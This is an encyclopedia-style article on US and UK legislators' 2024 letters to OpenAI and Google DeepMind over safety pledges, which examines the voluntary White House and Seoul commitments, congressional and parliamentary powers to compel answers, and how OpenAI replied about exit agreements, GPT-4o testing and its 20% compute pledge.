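# Legislators' letters to AI developers over safety lapses

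## Voluntary safety pledges and what a legislator's letter can compel

Since 2024, members of the United States Congress and the United Kingdom Parliament have written to artificial intelligence (AI) companies, alleging that the companies broke public promises about safety or released unsafe products, and asking them to explain themselves. The recipients include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Most of the American letters are oversight letters, in which legislators question a company and ask for a reply by a set date. The main British example was an open letter sent to Google DeepMind in 2025, which had no formal standing in either House of Parliament.

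What such a letter can achieve depends on what the company had promised and whether the legislators can compel it to answer. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, public pledges that no law requires a company to keep. Some were made by a single company, such as OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI. The White House commitments of July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, cover much of the industry.

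### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce the first set of voluntary AI commitments. The fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the eight that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed in July 2024.

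The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of eight pledges. The first is to red-team new models, which means having testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Companies promised to use both their own staff and outsiders, and to examine whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself. Another pledge is to publish a report with each significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of the adversarial tests. The companies also promised to share information about risks, to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated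 sound and images. The last two pledges are to research societal risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

A critic can check some of these pledges, such as a pledge to publish a report with each new model. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information or to "prioritize" a field of research.

The scope clause is ambiguous. Where a pledge mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every leading model since then. If it means the day of release, a company could release a model that only equals its rivals' without having pledged to test it or report on it. The examples favour the July 2023 reading but do not settle the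 question.

The text of the pledges also provides no penalty and no body to decide whether a company has kept its word. The White House described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), three technology lawyers, concluded that probably nobody could enforce the pledges directly, because they are neither statute nor regulation.

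The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, may offer an indirect route. It can act against deceptive business practices, which may include advertising a promise while breaking it. OpenAI, for instance, republished the whole list on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. But the commission would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is probably easier with a promise about privacy than with one about red-teaming. The commission also decides whether to bring such a case, and a legislator can only urge it to act.

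### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set of pledges on 21 May 2024. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has sixteen signatories. They include all seven companies from the July 2023 White House event, and Cohere and IBM from the September round. The other seven had not signed the American pledges: Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu.ai. The British government added more signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai.

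Much of the Seoul text repeats the White House one. One paragraph commits the signatories, in nearly the same words, to red-teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights, public reporting and other measures. The important addition is a safety framework, which each company promised to publish before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no precaution could do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

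That is a stronger promise than anything in the White House text, though the company itself sets the limit, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has exceeded it. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. Anyone can check whether a framework was published on time, but a company that publishes a weak one has arguably still kept its promise. Other clauses cover outside evaluation and public disclosure. The qualifications in those clauses later became the main point in dispute between British parliamentarians and Google DeepMind. As with the White House pledges, there is no penalty for a breach.

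### The government testing institutes

Both governments had meanwhile set up bodies that could test models for themselves. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Biden administration announced the American AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, as part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Letters from 2024 use the older names.

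Neither institute began with a legal right to demand a model, so both relied on companies to provide models for pre-deployment (pre-release) safety testing. In Britain, this worked poorly at first. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to such tests, but Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

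### What a letter can compel in the United States

Any member of Congress may write to a company and ask it anything, but lawyers disagree about the standing of such a request. Gannon (2017), in *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight*, an opinion for the Justice Department, concluded that members whom Congress has not authorised to conduct oversight can expect only "the voluntary cooperation of agency officials or private persons". Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, takes a broader view and cites a federal appeals court that recognised every member's constitutional standing to seek information from the executive. The disagreement matters little for an AI developer, because Rapallo accepts that an individual member may be unable to force a reply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*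 (2026), the standard handbook for congressional staff, members acting without the backing of their chamber or a committee generally cannot issue subpoenas.

As Rapallo explains, even a committee chair's letter has no legal force until a subpoena follows. A subpoena is a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents. Because one may well follow a chair's letter, companies often cooperate without it. In a House committee's two-year investigation of drug prices, staff obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without issuing any subpoenas. A letter from a few senators in the minority party is less likely to get the same result, because they cannot threaten a subpoena.

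The threat of a subpoena also varies by chamber. Most House committees now let the chair issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. In the Senate, the Congressional Research Service finds that only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations let the chair act without the ranking member's consent. Other Senate chairs need either that consent or a committee vote. Minority members can also propose a subpoena, but they need some votes from the majority party, and Rapallo concedes that they are unlikely to succeed.

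A company generally cannot challenge a congressional subpoena in court before refusing to comply. It has to refuse, wait for Congress to act, and then object, for example that the inquiry has no legislative purpose or that the demand is unreasonably broad. It cannot plead the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, which does not cover corporations.

Congress has two working methods of enforcement. One is criminal contempt, a misdemeanour punishable by a fine and up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal, the full House or Senate by custom votes on it, and the case goes to the US attorney in Washington. The executive branch then controls the prosecution, and a conviction punishes the refusal but may not produce the documents. The other method is a civil suit, in which a judge can order compliance and treat further defiance as contempt of court. A statute expressly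 authorises the Senate to bring such suits. It has an exception for executive officials who assert a governmental privilege, but none that would help a private company. In 2016 the Senate used this route against Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, and the court rejected his free-speech defence. The House has no equivalent statute but has sued successfully, although its right to do so can still be challenged. In theory, each chamber can also order an arrest on its own authority, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

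All of this is uncommon. Rapallo counts 23 floor votes for contempt in the two chambers between 1980 and 2022.

### When a false answer is a crime

A company may ignore a legislator's letter, but lying in reply can be a crime under two federal laws. Both depend on whether the letter is part of a committee's inquiry.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the government, or concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme. The statement need not be under oath. For Congress, however, the section covers only administrative matters, such as payroll claims and required filings, and investigations or reviews under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress". The Justice Department's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* explains that Congress wrote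 this limit partly to protect the free flow of letters from constituents. An argument that a senator's own office is an "office of the Congress" looks weak, because the Justice Department's explanation refers to congressional investigations that follow the chambers' rules, and a senator's private correspondence is hardly such an investigation.

Section 1505 (U.S. Code, 2011) makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry "by either House, or any committee of either House". "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, which includes making misleading statements and withholding or concealing documents. The offense does not require a subpoena. In *United States v. North* (1988), an Iran-Contra case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the White House aide Oliver North argued that Congress had not been properly exercising its power of inquiry when he gave his allegedly false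 answers. Judge Gesell disagreed, citing an earlier ruling that an inquiry begins when a committee chairman starts investigating a matter within the committee's jurisdiction. He added that section 1505 can cover literally true answers if the speaker knowingly means them to mislead.

The nearest precedent for a company's reply to a letter comes from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A House subcommittee chairman wrote to BP, accusing it of understating how fast oil was escaping and asking fifteen questions. According to the indictment in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Rainey* (2014), BP's reply defended a figure of 5,000 barrels a day and omitted internal estimates as high as 146,000. Prosecutors charged David Rainey, the BP executive who had supplied most of the information, with obstructing Congress. He argued, among other things, that the chairman had written in an individual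 capacity and that a subcommittee is not a "committee". The trial court agreed about subcommittees and dismissed the count. The appeals court reversed that ruling, so the obstruction statute, section 1505, does protect subcommittee inquiries. But in 2015 the trial judge dismissed the obstruction count again, and a jury acquitted Rainey of a separate charge of making false statements. The case shows that a misleading reply to a chairman's letter can lead to an indictment, but that a conviction is hard to obtain.

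An AI company that lied to a group of senators writing on their own behalf would therefore probably commit no crime under either section, but it might if it told the same lie to a committee chair who had opened an inquiry. A company that openly declines to answer is safe in both cases, at least until it receives a subpoena, so a cautious lawyer has some reason to recommend a short reply.

### What a letter can compel in the United Kingdom

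An open letter from members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords has no more legal force than one from any other group of citizens. The company does not have to reply, and Parliament has no procedure for following up unless a committee takes an interest.

Select committees, the cross-party groups that examine policy and government departments, usually begin with an invitation to give evidence or a written request for information. A company may decline either, but the committee also has a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records", which lets it order a witness to attend or a company to produce documents. Ignoring the order may be a contempt of Parliament, and so may misleading the committee. A witness who lies can be prosecuted for perjury only if the lie was told on oath, and committees seldom put witnesses on oath.

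A committee has only weak powers of enforcement. It cannot punish anyone itself and has to report the matter to its House. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. When the political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to appear before a committee in 2018, the Commons eventually found him in contempt and admonished him by resolution. A few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. The Commons Committee of Privileges has proposed making it a criminal offence to defy a summons without reasonable excuse, but this had not become law by 2025.

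A committee's power to compel also depends on where the recipient is. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, turned down repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018, which he could do without risk from California. That November, the founder of a small American software firm, who was visiting London, gave the same committee a cache of internal Facebook documents after a parliamentary officer came to his hotel with a warning. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a committee could at least serve an order on it, which would be harder with a developer that has no British presence.

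| Instrument | Who can use it | What happens if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| US letter from individual members | Any senator or representative, in either party | Nothing in law; the members can publicise the silence or ask a committee to act |
| US letter from a committee or subcommittee chair | The chair, on a matter within the committee's jurisdiction | No penalty, but a subpoena may follow; a false answer may be a crime |
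| US subpoena | A committee or subcommittee by vote; in most House committees and a few Senate bodies, the chair alone | Possible prosecution for contempt, or a civil suit and a court order |
| UK open letter | Any members of either House | Nothing in law |
| UK select committee request | The committee | No immediate penalty; the committee may issue a formal order |
| UK select committee order | A committee with power to send for persons, papers and records | The committee may report a contempt to its House; in modern practice the likely sanction is an admonishment |

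## What US legislators accused OpenAI of in 2024

Between 22 July and 8 August 2024, eight members of Congress sent three letters about safety to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Six were Democrats, one was an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and one was a Republican. They took nearly all their allegations from a whistleblower complaint and press reports from the previous three months, so the allegations were about as reliable as those sources.

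### The exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox (2024) published the first of these reports on 17 May. OpenAI was giving departing employees an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke its terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, refused to sign. He told the New York Times (in an article also carried by the NZ Herald) that his stake was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

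Altman responded on X the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that he "did not know this was happening". He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. In a second Vox report, on 22 May, Piper used leaked company papers to cast doubt on his claim not to have known. One was a letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Kwon admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and said that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023, and Gizmodo took the leaked documents to suggest that he did know.

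A signature is weak evidence that the signer read every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an April 2025 declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, saying that Altman had "directly lied" to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

Nobody disputed that the agreements existed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. Quartz reported that the ban remained in agreements where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The best-documented allegation therefore concerned a practice that OpenAI had renounced two months before the first letter. It remained unclear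 whether the company could still punish critics in other ways, for example by stopping them from selling their shares.

### Computing power and departures

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in mid-May. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but now disbanded it while it still had about 25 members. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

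Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. His sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike had partly confirmed it under his own name. In 2026, the New Yorker put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew.

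It was harder to show that OpenAI had broken the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI had given itself four years and could in theory have left most of the 20% until the last year. But it had just disbanded the team that was supposed to do the work.

Other safety staff had left too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which drew on Vox, counted departures since November 2023, and Fortune (2024) named eight more people in late August. These counts are suggestive, but people leave for different reasons. Of the seven, Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership, while Leopold Aschenbrenner had been fired. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the end of Superalignment was bad news even for readers who doubted that AI could threaten human existence,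 because OpenAI had repeatedly said that AI could do so.

### The tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May. In July the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three anonymous insiders said members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's preparedness framework, its procedure for checking whether a model could do catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

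The same article contains a fairly detailed defence. An unnamed representative of the testing team conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners. Even the employees who objected to the schedule had expected the model to pass.

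The evidence of haste was good, since OpenAI's own representative confirmed it. (Fortune (2024) later gave the figure as nine days, which makes little difference.) The evidence of a broken promise was much weaker, because the White House commitments of July 2023 required testing but set no minimum time for it, and none of the insiders said that OpenAI had skipped a test. A better reason for concern is that if a company rushes its checks on a model it expects to be harmless, outsiders may doubt that it would delay a more dangerous one later. That October, Fortune (2024) reported similar friction over o1, OpenAI's next major model, which many staff thought was not ready for release.

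### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 13 July the public learned of a letter that a lawyer for "one or more" OpenAI whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. It was dated 1 July and accompanied a formal complaint. Under an SEC rule, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains, companies may not impede people from telling the agency about possible securities violations. The text, available from Law360, lists four ways in which OpenAI's agreements allegedly broke the law:

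- The ban on criticism had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

For each of these, the lawyer cited cases in which the SEC had penalised a company over similar terms. In the first, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the engineering firm KBR even though it had agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees who had signed. On that precedent, OpenAI's retreat in May would not have protected it from a penalty for the earlier agreements.

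This was a serious legal argument backed by documents, but it came from one side, and the SEC had made no finding. Piper's reporting supported parts of it, particularly on secrecy. Her account of the agreement did not establish what was probably the gravest of the four charges, that OpenAI had required consent for reports to the government.

The complaint about exit agreements also bears on the other allegations. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter of 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws help them little, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. If they were right,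 an agreement that silences former staff not only wrongs the people who sign it but also makes every other safety promise harder to check, including the promises about testing and computing power. This is the best argument for treating the exit agreements as a safety matter, and all three letters to Altman relied on some version of it.

### The letter from five senators

Five senators signed the first letter, dated 22 July, and asked for answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They were Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont and Mark Warner of Virginia, and Angus King of Maine, an independent. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, but none of the five signed on behalf of a committee.

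The legislators wrote that press reports raised questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices, but they did not say that it had broken a promise. They cited national security as a reason for wanting answers, because OpenAI was working with defence and security agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure. Schatz's office later quoted him in blunter terms, saying that companies should be "holding up their end of the bargain".

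The letter has twelve numbered questions, some with several parts.

| Subject | What the senators asked | Kind of answer sought |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (question 1) | Does OpenAI plan to honour its 20% pledge? If so, how? If not, what share does safety research get? | A statement of plans; a figure only if the answer is no |
| Employee agreements (2, 3) | Will it confirm that it will not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as a power to stop them selling shares? | Promises |
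| Raising concerns (4, 6) | How can staff raise concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? Does OpenAI follow the rules against retaliation that it sets for its suppliers? | Facts |
| Security (5) | How does it prevent the theft of its models and research? | Facts |
| Outside and government testing (7, 8, 9) | Do independent experts test its systems before release? Does it plan to give them a role in testing and governance? Will it let US agencies test its next foundation model before release? | A fact, a statement of plans and a promise |
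| Monitoring after release (10, 11) | What misuse has it seen, and how large must a problem be before its monitoring would very probably catch it? Does it plan to publish assessments of released models? | Facts and a statement of plans |
| White House commitments (12) | How does it plan to meet them? | Documents |

OpenAI could answer some of these questions without revealing much. Kahn had reported that the Superalignment team never got its promised computing power, but the senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge, and wanted a percentage only if it did not. If OpenAI answered yes, it could describe its intentions and leave out what it had spent so far. The senators also described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources for "research on AI safety", which is looser than OpenAI's original promise and which OpenAI could interpret generously. It could answer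 the question about non-disparagement agreements by repeating an announcement from May. Although the senators cited the Post's article on GPT-4o, they never asked how long the tests had lasted or whether the company had followed its own framework.

Other questions were better. The question about shares concerned a means of pressure that OpenAI's May announcement had not clearly removed. Question 9 went further than the White House commitments, which did not name government agencies as testers. The senators supported it by citing Politico's report on the poor start to Britain's testing arrangements. Question 10 was the most technically demanding, because a useful answer would require OpenAI to estimate how much misuse its monitoring could miss.

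The questions about security came from a New York Times report of 4 July, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or, according to Fortune (2024), the FBI. Aschenbrenner then warned the board in a memo that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. When the senators asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, the press had already reported that at least one had, so OpenAI's answer would show how candid it was. The theft happened before OpenAI made the White House commitments, so it did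 not breach them.

### Senator Grassley's letter

OpenAI answered the five senators on 31 July. The next day Grassley (2024) sent a letter as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, with a deadline of 15 August. His staff had spoken with OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had long worked on whistleblower protection. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that he had received the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC directly and that his office had passed a copy to the Associated Press.

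He made three requests, which were more specific than most of the five senators' questions. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities and whether the company had allowed it, and requested the records of each case. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that period and how each had ended.

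The second request concerned the most serious charge in the whistleblower complaint, that employees needed permission to talk to the government. A list of refusals would have been powerful evidence, but a reply of "none" would have proved little, since employees who feared for their equity might never have asked. Requesting the updated agreements was safer, because a lawyer could read them to see whether they protected reports to regulators. The Press Herald (2024) reported that OpenAI had already said in July that it had removed the non-disparagement terms and that its policy protected employees who reported concerns to the authorities.

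Grassley made a significant mistake in describing the GPT-4o tests. He wrote that the Post had quoted multiple employees "admitting" that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. In the Post's article, both words come from one representative of the testing team, who said of the tests, "I definitely don't think we skirted". Grassley therefore presented a denial as an admission. His requests did not depend on the point, but a reader who relied on his letter alone would overestimate the evidence against OpenAI.

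### Senator Warren and Representative Trahan's letter

The third letter, from Massachusetts Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan (2024), is dated 8 August and had a deadline of 22 August. They gave it first to The Verge, which covered it in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). Their letter was the most openly accusatory of the three. They wrote that OpenAI's leadership appeared to have put profit before safety, and that they wanted to know whether Congress needed to intervene.

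Warren and Trahan also drew on OpenAI's reply to the five senators. The company had said that it opened an anonymous hotline for staff in March 2024. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether anyone had been penalized for using it. OpenAI had also cited its employee handbook, which allowed reports to government agencies. They asked for every version since January 2022, and which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. The last question mattered because the handbook would not protect employees if a restrictive contract overrode it.

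They asked questions about testing that the earlier senators had not. They requested an account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart of the review process showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked whether OpenAI's planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or stop a release.

Warren and Trahan's main example of a bypass was a 2022 test in India, in which Microsoft tried out a version of Bing that used the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had told the New York Times that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing once it found out. He had heard about the missing approval from others, and Microsoft at first denied that the test used GPT-4. By August, as Warren and Trahan noted, Microsoft had reversed its denial,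 which made the allegation much stronger. Later accounts also support it. The journalist Keach Hagey found that Altman had not told OpenAI's own board about the unapproved test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises her book. Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. So Microsoft seems to be to blame for the bypass, and the fair criticism of OpenAI is about how it responded. The test also took place months before OpenAI made its White House commitments.

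Warren and Trahan also misattributed a quotation. They wrote that the group behind the June open letter, Right to Warn, had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words come from an email that Kokotajlo sent to his team when he resigned. Right to Warn is addressed to AI companies in general and contains no such statement about OpenAI.

Warren and Trahan ended with Altman's own investments, which neither earlier letter had raised. Citing the Wall Street Journal, they valued these at $2.8 billion or more, including 7.6% of the discussion site Reddit. When OpenAI agreed a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's share price rose, adding $69 million to the value of his stake. Altman had also invested over $1 million in the chip developer Rain AI, and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. The holdings were a legitimate reason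 to ask about conflicts of interest, but their connection with safety was speculative. Warren and Trahan suggested that such deals "may strengthen" Altman's incentive to release products quickly, but cited no release that his investments had hastened. They asked for the company's conflicts policy, a list of any investigations by its audit committee, and whether anyone had required him to sell a holding or stay out of a decision.

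## How OpenAI answered, and whether it kept its pledges

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the five senators on 31 July 2024, nearly two weeks before their deadline. Altman posted a shorter statement on X the next day. He repeated the 20% pledge and mentioned talks with the US AI Safety Institute about early access to OpenAI's next model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, he also pointed out that the company had dropped the clauses on equity and silence in May. OpenAI appears not to have replied publicly to Grassley or to Warren and Trahan.

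Kwon argued that OpenAI treats safety as a job for the whole company. He described its preparedness framework and its Deployment Safety Board, and cited its endorsement of a Senate bill that would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. On security, he mentioned that OpenAI had recruited Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, and had closed accounts that hostile groups were using. He also pointed to a voice generator and the video generator Sora, which OpenAI had held back at least partly over safety concerns.

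OpenAI had a reasonable argument for spreading safety work across the company. After the Superalignment team broke up, it said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be cut off from everyone else. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument seriously, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case in May, when they called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The 20% pledge concerned future models, but as Kahn observed, this approach put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about how to control future ones.

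### The twelve questions and Kwon's answers

In *AI #76* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Kwon's letter with the senators' questions one by one. The table relies on his account but rates OpenAI more favorably on questions 5, 6 and 12.

| Question | What Kwon replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour the 20% pledge, and how? | Yes, but he listed no steps and gave no figures | Partly answered |
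| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement is mutual | Answered |
| 3. Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as a power to stop them selling shares? | It will not cancel vested equity; nothing about selling shares | Not answered |
| 4. How can staff raise concerns, and have any done so about cybersecurity? | There is an anonymous hotline; nothing on whether anyone had raised such concerns | Partly answered |
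| 5. How does it prevent theft of its models and research? | Restricted access, technical controls and other measures, in general terms | Answered |
| 6. Does it follow the rules against retaliation that it sets for suppliers? | He cited the employee handbook and the hotline, without comparing them with the supplier rules | Partly answered |
| 7. Do independent experts test its systems before release? | Yes | Answered |
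| 8. Does it plan to involve independent experts in testing and governance? | Yes | Answered |
| 9. Will it let US agencies test its next foundation model before release? | No commitment in the letter | Not answered |
| 10. What misuse has it seen, and what could its monitoring miss? | A few malicious users whom OpenAI had already reported; nothing on what monitoring could miss | Partly answered |
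| 11. Will it publish assessments of models already released? | Nothing | Not answered |
| 12. How will it meet the White House commitments? | He cited the commitments and OpenAI's general safety procedures, but not how it would meet each one | Partly answered |

Kwon answered four questions, partly answered five and left three unanswered. Three of the four he answered needed little more than a yes. His answer to the fourth, on preventing theft, was vague, but a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences.

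Kwon's silence about cybersecurity complaints is harder to defend. Given Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, OpenAI had almost certainly received some. Saying so would also have invited a question about why the company later fired Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts his claim that OpenAI penalised him for the kind of conversations with outsiders that were normal there. OpenAI may have had a good answer to that claim, but Kwon avoided having to give one.

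On question 9, some readers credited OpenAI with a promise it had not made, as Engadget did in its headline *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Altman had written only that his team was "working with" the institute on an agreement, and Mowshowitz objected that an agreement under negotiation is not yet a commitment.

Mowshowitz accepts that a company may refuse to answer a letter that has no legal force. He objects that Kwon wrote general statements where the senators had asked for a list of answers, which made the gaps hard to see. The objection seems fair, because if Kwon had openly declined to answer questions 3, 9 and 11, the senators would have known which questions to pursue.

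### What the 20% pledge covered

OpenAI made the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in slightly different words. At the top, the company says it is starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Superintelligence alignment means getting AI that is much smarter than people to do what people intend. A year later, Kwon, Altman and the senators each described the pledge differently.

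| Statement | Which computing power | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | What it had "secured to date" | Four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| The senators' question | "Its computing resources" | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply | What it "had secured" by July 2023 | "A multi-year period" | AI safety, across the company |
| Altman's post | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts, across the company |

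The senators' version of the pledge covered all of OpenAI's computing power, while the original covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. Kwon's wording was closer to the original on this point, but he did not tell the senators that they had misread the pledge. Readers could easily overlook the words "had secured". NDTV, for example, reported that OpenAI would allocate 20% of "its computing resources". Altman left out the qualification, which made the promise sound much bigger than it was.

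Press reports had disagreed about the pledge since the launch. The South China Morning Post wrote that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, while The Decoder took the pledge to mean a fifth of what the company had secured on that day. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, supported The Decoder's reading in an interview that month with the podcaster Daniel Filan, published as *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He spoke of "20% of the compute secured so far" and of solving the problem by mid-2027. His wording still leaves some doubt, because a company can secure computing power by contracting for chips that will arrive years later, and OpenAI did not explain whether such contracts counted.

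Kwon also told the senators that the pledge "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. He was right that it wasn't for one team alone. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Readers could understandably have thought the whole 20% was for the Superalignment team, because OpenAI introduced the team and the computing power in the same sentence of the opening paragraph.

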